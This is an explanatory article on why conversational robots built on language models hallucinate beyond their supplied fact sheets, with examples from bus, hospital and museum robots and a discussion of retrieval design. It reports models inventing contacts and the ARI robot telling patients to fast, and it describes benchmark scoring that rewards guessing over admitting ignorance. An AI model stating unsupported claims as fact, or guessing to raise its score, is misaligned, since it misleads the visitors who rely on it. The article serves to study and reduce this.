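# Hallucination in robot dialogue: keeping a conversational model to the information it is given

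## What a talking robot answers from, and what counts as going beyond it

A conversational robot answers people's spoken questions, usually in a place where staff would otherwise do it, such as a reception desk, museum, library or bus. Older robots of this kind mostly chose from sentences written in advance. Many newer ones use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces an answer by continuing the text in front of it, a word or part of a word at a time. The operator gives the model limited information about the place and expects it to keep to that, but the model often produces fluent statements of fact that the information doesn't support. These are usually called hallucinations.

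In a typical case, the developers of a robot assistant for public transport gave a language model some background on the robot's role. When someone asked about the experiment the robot was part of, the model invented researchers, email addresses and research questions. Telling the model not to make things up did not solve the problem. Adding the real names to the background text would have fixed only that one question, and people can ask a robot about anything. The developers judged that they would never finish patching problems one by one, and went back to having a person type the answers.

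The developers described this in a short case report that names no project. The robot was probably the one in *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses* (2025), by Axelsson, Vaddadi and colleagues, a field trial on a self-driving shuttle north of Stockholm in spring 2023. There, 57 recruited passengers rode in groups of two or three with an agent called Elin, a robot head on one ride and a voice from the ceiling on the other. They believed Elin was autonomous, but a hidden operator clicked on prepared lines or typed new ones. There was a fixed apology for questions outside the script: "Sorry! I am not programmed to be able to respond to that." Some passengers asked how to get from their stop to the nearest train station, but Elin generally could not help them because looking up a route and typing it out took longer than they were willing to wait.

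### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*When Robots Get Chatty* (Allgeuer, Ali and Wermter, 2024) includes the prompts behind NICOL, a humanoid robot at the University of Hamburg that has a head and two arms and works at a table. With these prompts, we can follow a question through the robot to see where an invented answer gets in. Suppose someone asks NICOL whether it has legs.

Software detects speech in the sound from the microphone and records it. A speech recogniser then turns the recording into text, which takes NICOL between a quarter and half a second. Only this text goes on to the language model, so tone of voice and background noise are lost. Pointing is lost too, unless another program reports it in words. Nothing in the text marks the words that the recogniser got wrong.

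Next, a program called the chat manager assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the visitor does not see. NICOL's system prompt gives the robot's name, builders and location, mentions a head, two arms and two five-fingered hands, and lists the actions the model can trigger. The conversation so far follows. The model also receives information from the cameras, but only as text. An object detector examines the table, and the model gets a line listing, say, a banana, a pear, a lemon and a red bowl. The visitor's question comes last, along with a reminder to respond in the first person as NICOL.

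All of this makes up the *supplied context*, which is everything the model is given when it answers. If the robot draws on many documents, the context also includes passages that a search program has just fetched because they seem relevant to the question. Engineers call that step *retrieval* and the whole arrangement *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

The language model now writes its answer. It can draw on the information it was given and on *built-in knowledge*, which it absorbed in training (papers call this "parametric knowledge"). NICOL uses built-in knowledge to pick the lemon when asked to point at the sour fruit. The output doesn't mark which words came from which source. NICOL's software separates out the action commands and any remarks not meant for speech, then sends the rest to a speech synthesiser, which reads it all in the same voice.

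NICOL replied that it had no legs and that a stable base supported its body. Its system prompt mentions neither legs nor a base. Allgeuer and colleagues list the exchange as a success, saying that the robot "confidently infers facts about its morphology". That it has no legs is a fair inference from a prompt that lists its other body parts. The claim about the stable base is harder to defend, since nothing in the prompt implies it.

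Newer models can take in sound and images directly, as *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) described. This merges some of the steps, but the answer still comes from the same two places.

### A small invented hospital

The remaining definitions are easier to hold on to with an example. Imagine a reception robot in a hospital; the hospital, the robot and the facts are all invented. Its fact sheet reads, in full:

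> The café is open from 9 to 4. The lift is to the left of the entrance.

The sheet contains nothing about radiology and nothing about parking, although visitors will certainly ask about both.

A *supported answer* is one in which every factual claim is stated in the supplied context or follows from it. For example, the sheet does not mention noon, but it supports telling a visitor that the café is open at noon because noon falls within the listed hours. The robot can say whether the café is open *now* only if the supplied context includes the time. The sheet gives hours but no days, so it is unclear whether the café is open on Sundays, and a careful operator would treat that question as one the sheet does not answer.

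A *hallucination* is a factual claim that the supplied context does not support, whether or not it is true. Each claim is checked separately, since one sentence can hold several. Suppose the context includes the lift's location but not which departments it serves. In the answer "The lift is to the left of the entrance and takes you up to radiology", the first claim is then supported and the second is a hallucination, so the answer as a whole is unsupported.

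The supplied context in this definition includes the conversation so far, and therefore the model's own earlier output, but that output should not count as evidence for anything. NICOL deliberately adds such output to the context. When a new object appears on the table, the chat manager prompts the model for some facts about it and leaves the reply in the history, where it can shape later answers. If such text counted as support, a robot that had once invented a closing time could repeat it without the repetition being counted as a hallucination.

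"Where is radiology?" is an *unanswerable question* for this robot because the answer is not in its supplied context, even if a porter could easily give it. The right response is *abstention*, which means saying that it does not have the information. The sentence the robot uses to say so, whether fixed or guided by instructions, is the *fallback reply*, like Elin's apology on the bus. A *false refusal* occurs when the robot says it does not have information that is in its context, such as the café's closing time. Two kinds of software help find errors in the robot's answers. A *support checker* is a second model or program that tests whether an answer is supported, before or after the robot speaks it. A *judge model* is a language model that grades test answers or logged ones.

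*Grounding* here means tying an answer to the supplied context. Robotics papers also use the word in two other senses. Allgeuer and colleagues use it for connecting the model's language to the robot's physical surroundings, senses and abilities, so that "lemon" refers to the lemon on the table. Hunt and colleagues use it for what two speakers do to establish shared knowledge of a situation, a sense that goes back to the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. A robot could do well on both and still give an answer that its context doesn't support, such as the wrong floor for a radiology department.

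### Unsupported is not the same as false

A claim can be true or false whether or not the sheet supports it. Suppose that in the invented hospital, radiology really is on the second floor, the car park charges visitors, and the café has closed early today because of a staff shortage.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "The lift is to the left of the entrance." | "The café is open until four." The sheet gives that hour, but today the café closed at two. |
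| **Not supported** | "Radiology is on the second floor." It is, but nothing on the sheet told the robot so. | "Visitors can park free of charge." The sheet does not mention parking, and the car park charges. |

The model took the café answer from its sheet, which is wrong and needs updating. The radiology answer is correct but didn't come from the sheet. That should worry the operator more, because the same process will produce the parking answer tomorrow, and a visitor can't tell by listening which answers came from the sheet.

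Not everyone defines hallucination this way, and the differences matter when a supplier quotes a hallucination rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that what a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) measures depends on the definition chosen.

The definition of hallucination that suits a reception robot comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the source document did not support it, except for paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. Their trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70 percent of them. When a summary included material from outside the article, that material was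 wrong over 90 percent of the time. Those systems were weak by today's standards, and a current model's additions would more often be right about the world in general. That is less clear for the floor plan of a particular hospital, which the model's training text may never have described.

Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may use background knowledge if this improves the summary and the result is factual. For example, one of their systems correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. A museum might reasonably let its robot talk about Rembrandt from built-in knowledge in the same way. Such an answer is permitted but still unsupported, and the museum has no text of its own to check it against.

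Training data can also count as a legitimate source. *HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines hallucination as inconsistency with either the input or the training data, and separates it from factual error. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is factually correct but hallucinated. A model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest summer games is out of date but, by this definition, not hallucinating. The benchmark's three new tests all concern training data, so a good score on them is weak evidence about a reception robot, whose answer about parking could match its training data perfectly and still not be information the hospital gave it.

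Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to make definitions consistent by asking evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call that reply a hallucination, but someone who tests general knowledge would not.

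These choices are fairly easy for the hospital robot. The operator's facts and the sensor reports count as the truth, the model receives all of them, and the sheet overrides both the model's built-in knowledge and anything a visitor says. If a visitor says the café stays open until six, that becomes part of the supplied context, but the robot should not repeat it to anyone as a fact.

Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination is in one respect too lenient for a talking robot. They count a claim as a hallucination only if the chosen source of truth makes it false, and they label a claim "unknown" if the source leaves it open. If the source is the fact sheet, which doesn't include radiology's location, any location the robot gives for radiology is labeled "unknown", even if it sends a patient to the wrong end of the building.

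### Claims that contradict, claims that add, and claims about the robot

"The café closes at five" contradicts the sheet. Contradictions are the easiest unsupported claims to catch, because they can be checked against a specific sentence. A contradiction can still be factually correct. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. An operator should still want the robot to follow the context, because opening hours change, and the sheet may be right when the model's training data is out of date.

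"The café serves hot lunches" adds information that is not on the sheet, as does any answer about radiology. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls content that goes beyond the prompt or the retrieved passages "context fabrication". Nothing on the sheet contradicts the claim about hot lunches, so a checker that tests only for contradictions will not flag it.

Papers often call contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and additions "extrinsic" ones, but usage varies. Bang and colleagues, for instance, use "intrinsic" for claims that the input does not support and "extrinsic" for conflicts with training data. The words "contradicts" and "adds" are less likely to be misread.

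A robot can also hallucinate about itself or its surroundings, for example by saying "I have told radiology you are on your way" or "The lift is just behind me." These claims also contradict the given information or add to it, but they deserve separate attention because the facts that would support them, such as which way the robot is facing or whether it can send a message, are easy to leave off a sheet about the building. On the bus, Elin's scripted response to passengers' suggestions was "I will let my programmers know that." A member of the research team was at the controls and could keep that promise, but the same sentence would be a hallucination if it came from a language model that had no way to contact anyone.

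Visitors ask a robot about itself more than an operator might expect. Axelsson and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort passengers' requests for information. When Elin had a robot's head, 35 percent of the requests were about locations and directions, and about 20 percent were about Elin, such as whether it could see the passengers, how old it was, or whether it liked its job. When Elin was a voice in the ceiling, about 13 percent were about Elin. These passengers were meeting a novelty on a short ride. Regular visitors to a hospital may lose interest in a robot's age, but they may well keep asking whether it can see them or call a nurse.

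## Why the model answers beyond its information

ARI is a humanoid robot that talked with patients and their companions in a hospital memory clinic. A language model wrote its replies from a prompt containing information about the hospital. In one exchange, a user said "We are hungry", and ARI gave directions to the café but added that "you should fast before your visit". The prompt did not mention fasting. Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* that a patient would have gone hungry because of this remark. They had a similar problem with advice on how long to wait for medication to wear off before driving.

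### One prediction from two sources

For each word it adds, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next word and picks one. The probabilities depend on the supplied context and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that were adjusted in training and hold its built-in knowledge. The calculation combines both sources, and no step checks whether the operator's information supports the next word.

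Once ARI had given the directions and added "but", the prompt contained little information about what should come next. Text about hospital visits often tells patients to fast, so a phrase about fasting was probably a likely continuation. This explanation is a reconstruction, but Addlesee and colleagues also attribute the remark to training and call it a "world-knowledge hallucination".

Some researchers have studied how the context and memorised knowledge compete inside a model by examining attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the word being predicted. Early work found some heads that promoted the answer in the context and others that promoted the memorised one, which suggested that an engineer might turn down the second group. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes a later study which found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the sources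 changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore not a reliable way to make a model follow its context.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that give a model text contradicting what it learned in training and record which of the two its answer follows. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

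They measured this with a *memorisation ratio*. If the model gives the original answer *o* times and the substituted answer *s* times, the ratio is *o*/(*o* + *s*), so a model that always follows the passage scores zero. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15 percent in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent in one with 11 billion. It also rose when the model had trained with less relevant passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a ratio below 4 percent on one standard question set for a model that had trained with many passages per question. That model also used its built-in knowledge more when the passages contained the answer less often. It seems that the more useful passages are in training, the more closely a model learns to follow them.

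Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. Swapping one name can leave a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a wrong answer, such as one describing the royal palace in Néma, the supposed capital of the Kingdom of France. They then gave eight models a choice between the memorised answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The table shows the memorisation ratio for two of the models on questions about people, places and works.

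| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two for the new answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Two for the new answer, one for the memorised answer | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for each | 43.0% | 65.4% |

Even these older models usually followed a coherent passage when nothing else in the context disagreed with it. Adding one passage that agreed with their training was enough to change that. An operator who leaves last year's brochure in the document store with this year's may therefore get last year's opening hours, if the model learned them in training.

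Facts that change over time, such as opening hours, menus and exhibitions, need particular care. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports tests of how readily different kinds of fact in the context changed a model's answer. The strongest and most consistent predictor that the context would fail to change the answer was that the fact varied over time or was in dispute. The danger is probably slight for a small hospital café, whose hours may never have appeared in the training text, and greater for a famous museum.

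In all these experiments, though, the supplied context contained an answer. ARI's prompt contained nothing about fasting, so the model had no instruction to override. A model could follow every passage faithfully and still answer questions that none of them covers.

### Training and tests that reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model so often answers instead of saying that it doesn't know. The explanation has one part for each of the two main stages of training.

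In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. This works well for things that follow patterns, such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other facts about the person. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

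Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and plausible errors. They show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. The sorting test contains equal shares of valid statements and errors, so if there is no pattern to learn, the error rate in sorting is one half, and the formula gives an error rate in writing close to one. A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

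The floor on which a hospital keeps its radiology department is an arbitrary fact of this kind. If neither the training text nor the information sheet contains it, any answer the model gives is a guess.

Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Older robots that chose from prewritten sentences came close to this design. The question is why the model doesn't learn to abstain in post-training, the second stage, which turns the imitator of text into an assistant.

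Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0, so even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give some, but under its grading scale "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

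They propose a penalty for errors. The test should state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but that doesn't match its own formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.)

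| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Giving the model documents to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

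The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that this kind of grading makes hallucinations persist is plausible but less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it abstained more. The rule also works only if a model's confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this on three small open models without any supplied context. They found questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then reworded the prompts in harmless ways until some answers went wrong. Depending on the model and setting, they classed 9 to 43 percent of cases as errors made with high certainty, which a confidence threshold would not catch.

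These tests pose a further problem for a reception robot because they score answers only on whether they are true. A correct answer from built-in knowledge earns full marks even when the supplied context does not support it. If the model has learned where radiology is, even a very strict penalty for wrong answers would encourage it to say so. Better grading of this sort would reduce false answers but would not teach the model to keep to the information it is given.

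Robot builders can create the same incentive in their own tests. Addlesee and colleagues put 100 questions to ARI and found an error rate of 11.5 percent, down from 29.2 percent with the previous system. They counted both wrong information and no information as errors. That was reasonable, since the robot was supposed to answer these questions. But a team that tuned its robot on this number alone would have no reason to make it admit ignorance rather than guess.

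### Passages that are close to an answer

A robot with many documents relies on a search program to retrieve relevant passages, and the program usually returns the closest matches whether or not they contain the answer. A question about parking may bring back a passage about bicycle racks. The model then has text on roughly the right subject and can easily continue it into an answer that the passage doesn't support.

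Xie and colleagues saw an early form of this when they gave models a passage unrelated to the person or thing in the question. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time but took an answer from the irrelevant passage 18 percent of the time. Llama 2, a small open model, took its answer from the passage 92 percent of the time.

Passages that contain part of the answer are harder to handle. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by whether the supplied text is enough to answer them. It defines a context as *sufficient* if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

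Joren and colleagues compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved passages. With passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100 percent of questions to 18.6 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1 to 52 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. The researchers suspect that any context makes a model more confident. These figures alone do not prove it, because some of the passages contained the answer, and a model should abstain less when it has the answer.

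Better evidence comes from 115 difficult questions for which people judged whether the context was sufficient. They judged it insufficient for 45 percent of the questions, and the models responded to those as follows.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 46.2% |
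| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 44.2% |

The last column is the one that matters for a robot, because it includes correct answers that the context didn't support. GPT-4o had the lowest share of wrong answers, but it still answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined. The percentages are rough because they are based on about 52 questions.

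On larger question sets, which a model rather than people had sorted, the strongest models answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases where the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that the model sometimes had a fifty-fifty chance on a yes-or-no question, and often could answer from built-in knowledge alone. In other cases it used the context for one part of the answer and built-in knowledge for the rest. One question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The context listed the actresses without their roles, and the model supplied the role.

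That is a useful skill for a researcher. In the invented hospital, a model using the same skill would take "The lift is to the left of the entrance" from the sheet and make up which floor radiology is on. The answer would sound more trustworthy than a pure invention because half of it would be correct, and a visitor who could see the lift would have some reason to believe the rest.

A model may answer beyond its information even when it is told how to decline. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages and told it to reply "Answer not found in the given context" if the answer wasn't there. The prompt also asked for the model's reasoning and the page it relied on. On batches without a relevant page, the model gave a false answer 54.3 percent of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them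 showing the correct refusal, made no significant difference.

The test was demanding because the search program had ranked these pages highly, so many of them probably looked relevant, and a batch could hold dozens. Some batches may also have contained the answer on an unmarked page, which would make the true rate lower. It is much easier to see that an answer is missing from a two-sentence fact sheet, so the result applies more directly to a museum or library robot with a large document store.

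Wang and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the model started with the least promising pages. It then had to reject an average of 3.8 batches before reaching the right one, compared with fewer than 0.5 in the normal order, which gave it more chances to invent an answer. Its final accuracy fell considerably. They concluded that the "bias to answer" is too ingrained for prompting alone to remove, but they tested only one model, so this may not be true of others.

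### What conversation adds

Most of these experiments used one complete question at a time, but visitors don't talk like that. Someone who has asked about the café may then ask "And on Sundays?", which doesn't mention the café. A search for those words alone could just as easily return the ward's visiting hours.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, measured how much this hurts performance. They took 750 questions that each required several facts and split each one into a series of remarks. The simulated user first said what they wanted to know, then added a clue with each turn, for example that a series "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". The researchers ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using seven retrieval methods or none. They also gave the same systems each question whole.

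With every retrieval method, answers were worse in conversation. The score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. It fell by an average of 11.7 percent when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest remark. An earlier study that Handa and Azad built on found an average drop of 39 percent without retrieval on six other kinds of task, such as writing code.

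Part of the loss happened in the search. Handa and Azad also put all the clues into a single message, which kept the content of the question but changed its wording. A standard keyword search then found 18.6 percent of the needed passages, down from 45.6 percent for the original question. Retrieval methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords were much less sensitive to the wording.

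The rest of the loss happened after the search. Even when the system had found every necessary passage in both versions, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. The evidence had arrived over several turns, and the models often failed to combine it.

Conversation also made the systems less consistent. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and compared the best results with the worst. The gap grew by 47 percent in conversation, while the best results fell by only 1.9 points. A builder who hears a good answer in one test conversation has therefore learned little about how well the system will answer the next visitor.

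These puzzles required several facts, and questions at a reception desk are mostly simpler. But the scoring was more lenient than a visitor would be, because it counted only the best answer in each conversation. A system could guess wrong twice before answering correctly and still receive full marks, while a visitor might have left after the first wrong guess.

A wrong answer can also affect later turns, because it stays in the supplied context. Simhi and colleagues refer to earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model's first mistake leads to increasingly elaborate false explanations. If a robot has wrongly told someone that radiology is on the third floor, and the person then asks which way to turn when leaving the lift, the robot may invent a corridor to fit its first answer.

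People also expect something with a face and a voice to respond when they speak to it, and designers often build robots that do. ARI's earlier system replied to every turn, even when patients were talking to their companions. When it couldn't handle a request, it gave a tip such as "I'm not sure, but I can help you with directions and menu information." The version with a language model could tell jokes, run quizzes and answer many of the unexpected requests directly. Patients and staff reported that it was much better.

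The new system was probably better company, which mattered to people who often spent a whole day at the clinic waiting for appointments and results. But the old system's tip was a fallback reply, and the new system often used built-in knowledge where the old one had admitted its limits. If a model may use general knowledge to name a Queen song, no clear boundary stops it from using general knowledge about fasting. Addlesee and colleagues did not test how much the broader role contributed to such remarks, so this part of the explanation is based on the design and a few examples.

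### What has changed in newer models

The tendency to repeat a memorised answer when a clear passage contradicts it has weakened most. It was common in the models Longpre and colleagues tested in 2021 but rare in Xie and colleagues' tests two years later, as long as the passage was coherent and unopposed. More recent evidence points to the opposite problem, in which a model abandons correct knowledge because the context contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for built-in knowledge fell from 89.2 percent to 33.7 percent when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. This change is mostly good for a robot that is meant to follow its sheet, but it also makes an outdated sheet, or the wrong passage from a search, more likely to decide the answer.

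Guessing has declined too, but it is harder to say by how much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. It also describes the problem as "stubbornly hard to fully solve", though neither statement is about robots given a fact sheet.

The figures on insufficient passages all come from models released in 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the later Gemini 3 family is better in general, but they did not test whether it abstains more often. Current models may well do so. A builder can't safely assume that the old rates still apply or that the problem has gone away.

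Models from 2026 still do worse when a question arrives in pieces over a conversation than when they get it whole. In Handa and Azad's study, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Google's Gemma-4-31B was only fifth on whole questions but lost just 0.7 points. However, its results varied almost twice as much from run to run in conversation as on whole questions.

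## Writing the information and the instructions

A builder who wants a robot to keep to its information has to write both the facts and the instructions for using them. The facts come first, because no instruction can make the robot give the right opening hours if the facts don't include them.

### Start with the questions people ask

A fact sheet copied from an organisation's website often won't answer what people ask. Sastre, Moncecchi and Rosá (2026), in *Derivation Prompting*, gave language models 17 web pages from an engineering school in Uruguay and tested them on 135 questions that students had emailed to its advice office. None of the six set-ups they tried gave more than five complete and correct answers, and each gave between 61 and 95 answers that contained no information. Some of those answers may have missed something that was on the pages, but all six set-ups did badly, so the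 pages probably didn't cover most of what students wanted to know.

Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, started with questions that patients had asked a robot in a memory clinic, about things like directions, the café menu and visiting hours, and then wrote a 600-word passage that answered 50 of them. This was for an experiment, but a builder should also start with users' questions and then write the information to answer them.

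The questions people ask a robot depend on where it is. Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026), in *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, took an android head called Kim to three public buildings in Stuttgart and gave it different information in each. At the tourist office, Kim had information on tours, tickets, and bus and train times, and at the library it had opening hours and the locations of book categories. At the building authority it had the relevant laws, but the people who talked to it there were more likely to be staff than members of the public with a planning question. The study measured how people felt about Kim and did not check its answers, so we can't tell whether the laws were useful to the people at the building authority.

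Even a well-prepared robot will get many questions that its builders didn't expect. Garello, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Gen Museum Guides*, tested a guide robot called Alter-Ego on 34 people in a maritime museum, who asked an average of 7.29 questions each. Alter-Ego answered 3.71 of these satisfactorily, said it didn't have the information for 2.25, and failed to understand 1.26. One visitor wanted to know how fast a ship had been. The researchers had no category for confident wrong answers, so a few invented answers may have gone uncounted. Kucia, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Museums More Interactive?*, studied a computer that answered spoken questions for a month at an art exhibition in Warsaw. Only 142 of the 727 questions were about the exhibition.

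Before there is a robot, a builder can collect questions from emails, from staff at the desk, or by having a hidden operator answer for a few days, as was done on the bus. Someone who knows the place should then answer each question or add it to a list of those the robot will not be able to answer.

### Write the facts, including the missing ones

Each fact should make sense on its own, because a search program may fetch a sentence without the one before it. For example, the sheet should say "The hospital café is closed at weekends", not "It is closed at weekends".

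Some facts change too often for a fixed sheet. Addlesee's hospital questions included what was for lunch that day and how long it was until an appointment. A language model has no clock, so a program has to write the current time into the context whenever someone asks a question. It has to add the day's menu too. If today's menu hasn't arrived, the program should remove yesterday's and write "Today's menu is not available".

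Alter-Ego's prompt organises changing information well. It has five parts: a description of the robot, its current location, the areas it has and hasn't visited, information about nearby artworks, and the conversation so far. When the robot moves to another area, a program updates the prompt, including each artwork's position relative to the robot. The prompt omits details of artworks elsewhere, which keeps it short and reduces the delay before an answer.

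The sheet should also list the information the robot lacks. For the invented hospital, one entry might be "The location of radiology is not on this sheet." This is an untested precaution, but it means the model can read that the information is missing instead of having to infer it. Such entries also help a search program. The closest match to a question about parking, for example, is then a line stating that the robot has no information about parking, instead of a passage about bicycle racks.

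The list can only cover questions that somebody has thought of, and it needs maintenance. If a staff member adds radiology's location but forgets to delete the old entry, the sheet will contradict itself.

### Put everything in the prompt if it fits

If the prompt contains all the facts, the system doesn't need a search step that could miss one. The two sentences about the invented hospital fit easily, and a passage like Addlesee's would too.

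It is harder to say how much information is too much. Sastre and colleagues compared a prompt containing all 17 web pages with one containing only the three most relevant pieces. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, 47 of the 135 answers were false or partly false with the full prompt, compared with 37 with the shorter one. With the larger Claude 3 Opus, the figures were nearly the same, at 32 and 30. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better, so a builder with a few dozen pages should try both.

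Response speed also matters. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in the United States, visitors can talk to a life-sized digital Roosevelt that draws on part of a collection of about 300,000 records. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026), in *The Living Library*, report that visitors waited an average of 2.8 seconds for the first word. Longer prompts increased the wait, but stopping to search before answering had the largest effect, and the size of the collection mattered less.

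A robot at a single desk can usually do without retrieval. A museum robot can often manage by loading one room's information at a time, as Alter-Ego does. Retrieval makes sense for collections too large to load all at once or one part at a time.

### How retrieval works

The Warsaw exhibition had 226 documents, including books, art magazines and biographies. Before the opening, a program cut them into 11,596 pieces, called *chunks*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises making chunks small enough for the search software to process, but coherent and complete enough to be useful on their own.

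In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) compared several ways of splitting Wikipedia articles into chunks. Chunks that ended at the end of a sentence gave better results than chunks cut off at a fixed length. Until the supplied text became very long, these sentence-based chunks also did as well as chunks made by grouping sentences by meaning, which needs more computation. Many builders make neighbouring chunks overlap so that nothing gets lost at the boundary, but a 20 percent overlap created 25 percent more chunks without improving the answers. They recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens (words or parts of words) with no overlap.

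The program then converts each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a visitor asks a question, the program converts that as well and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (**e**<sub>q</sub> · **e**<sub>d</sub>) / (‖**e**<sub>q</sub>‖ ‖**e**<sub>d</sub>‖)

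Here **e**<sub>q</sub> and **e**<sub>d</sub> are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Embeddings can connect "Where can I get lunch?" with a passage about the café, even though the two share no important words. Keyword search can't do that, but it is good at finding rare terms such as a painter's surname. A hybrid search runs both and combines the rankings, for example by giving each chunk 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list and adding up the points.

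*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends hybrid search for systems in public use, but it can do worse than embedding search alone. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), embedding search put a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 16.3 percent of questions, compared with 14.9 percent for hybrid search and 10.5 percent for keyword search. All three figures are low because the collection held only about 2 percent of Wikipedia. A builder should compare the methods on questions from real visitors.

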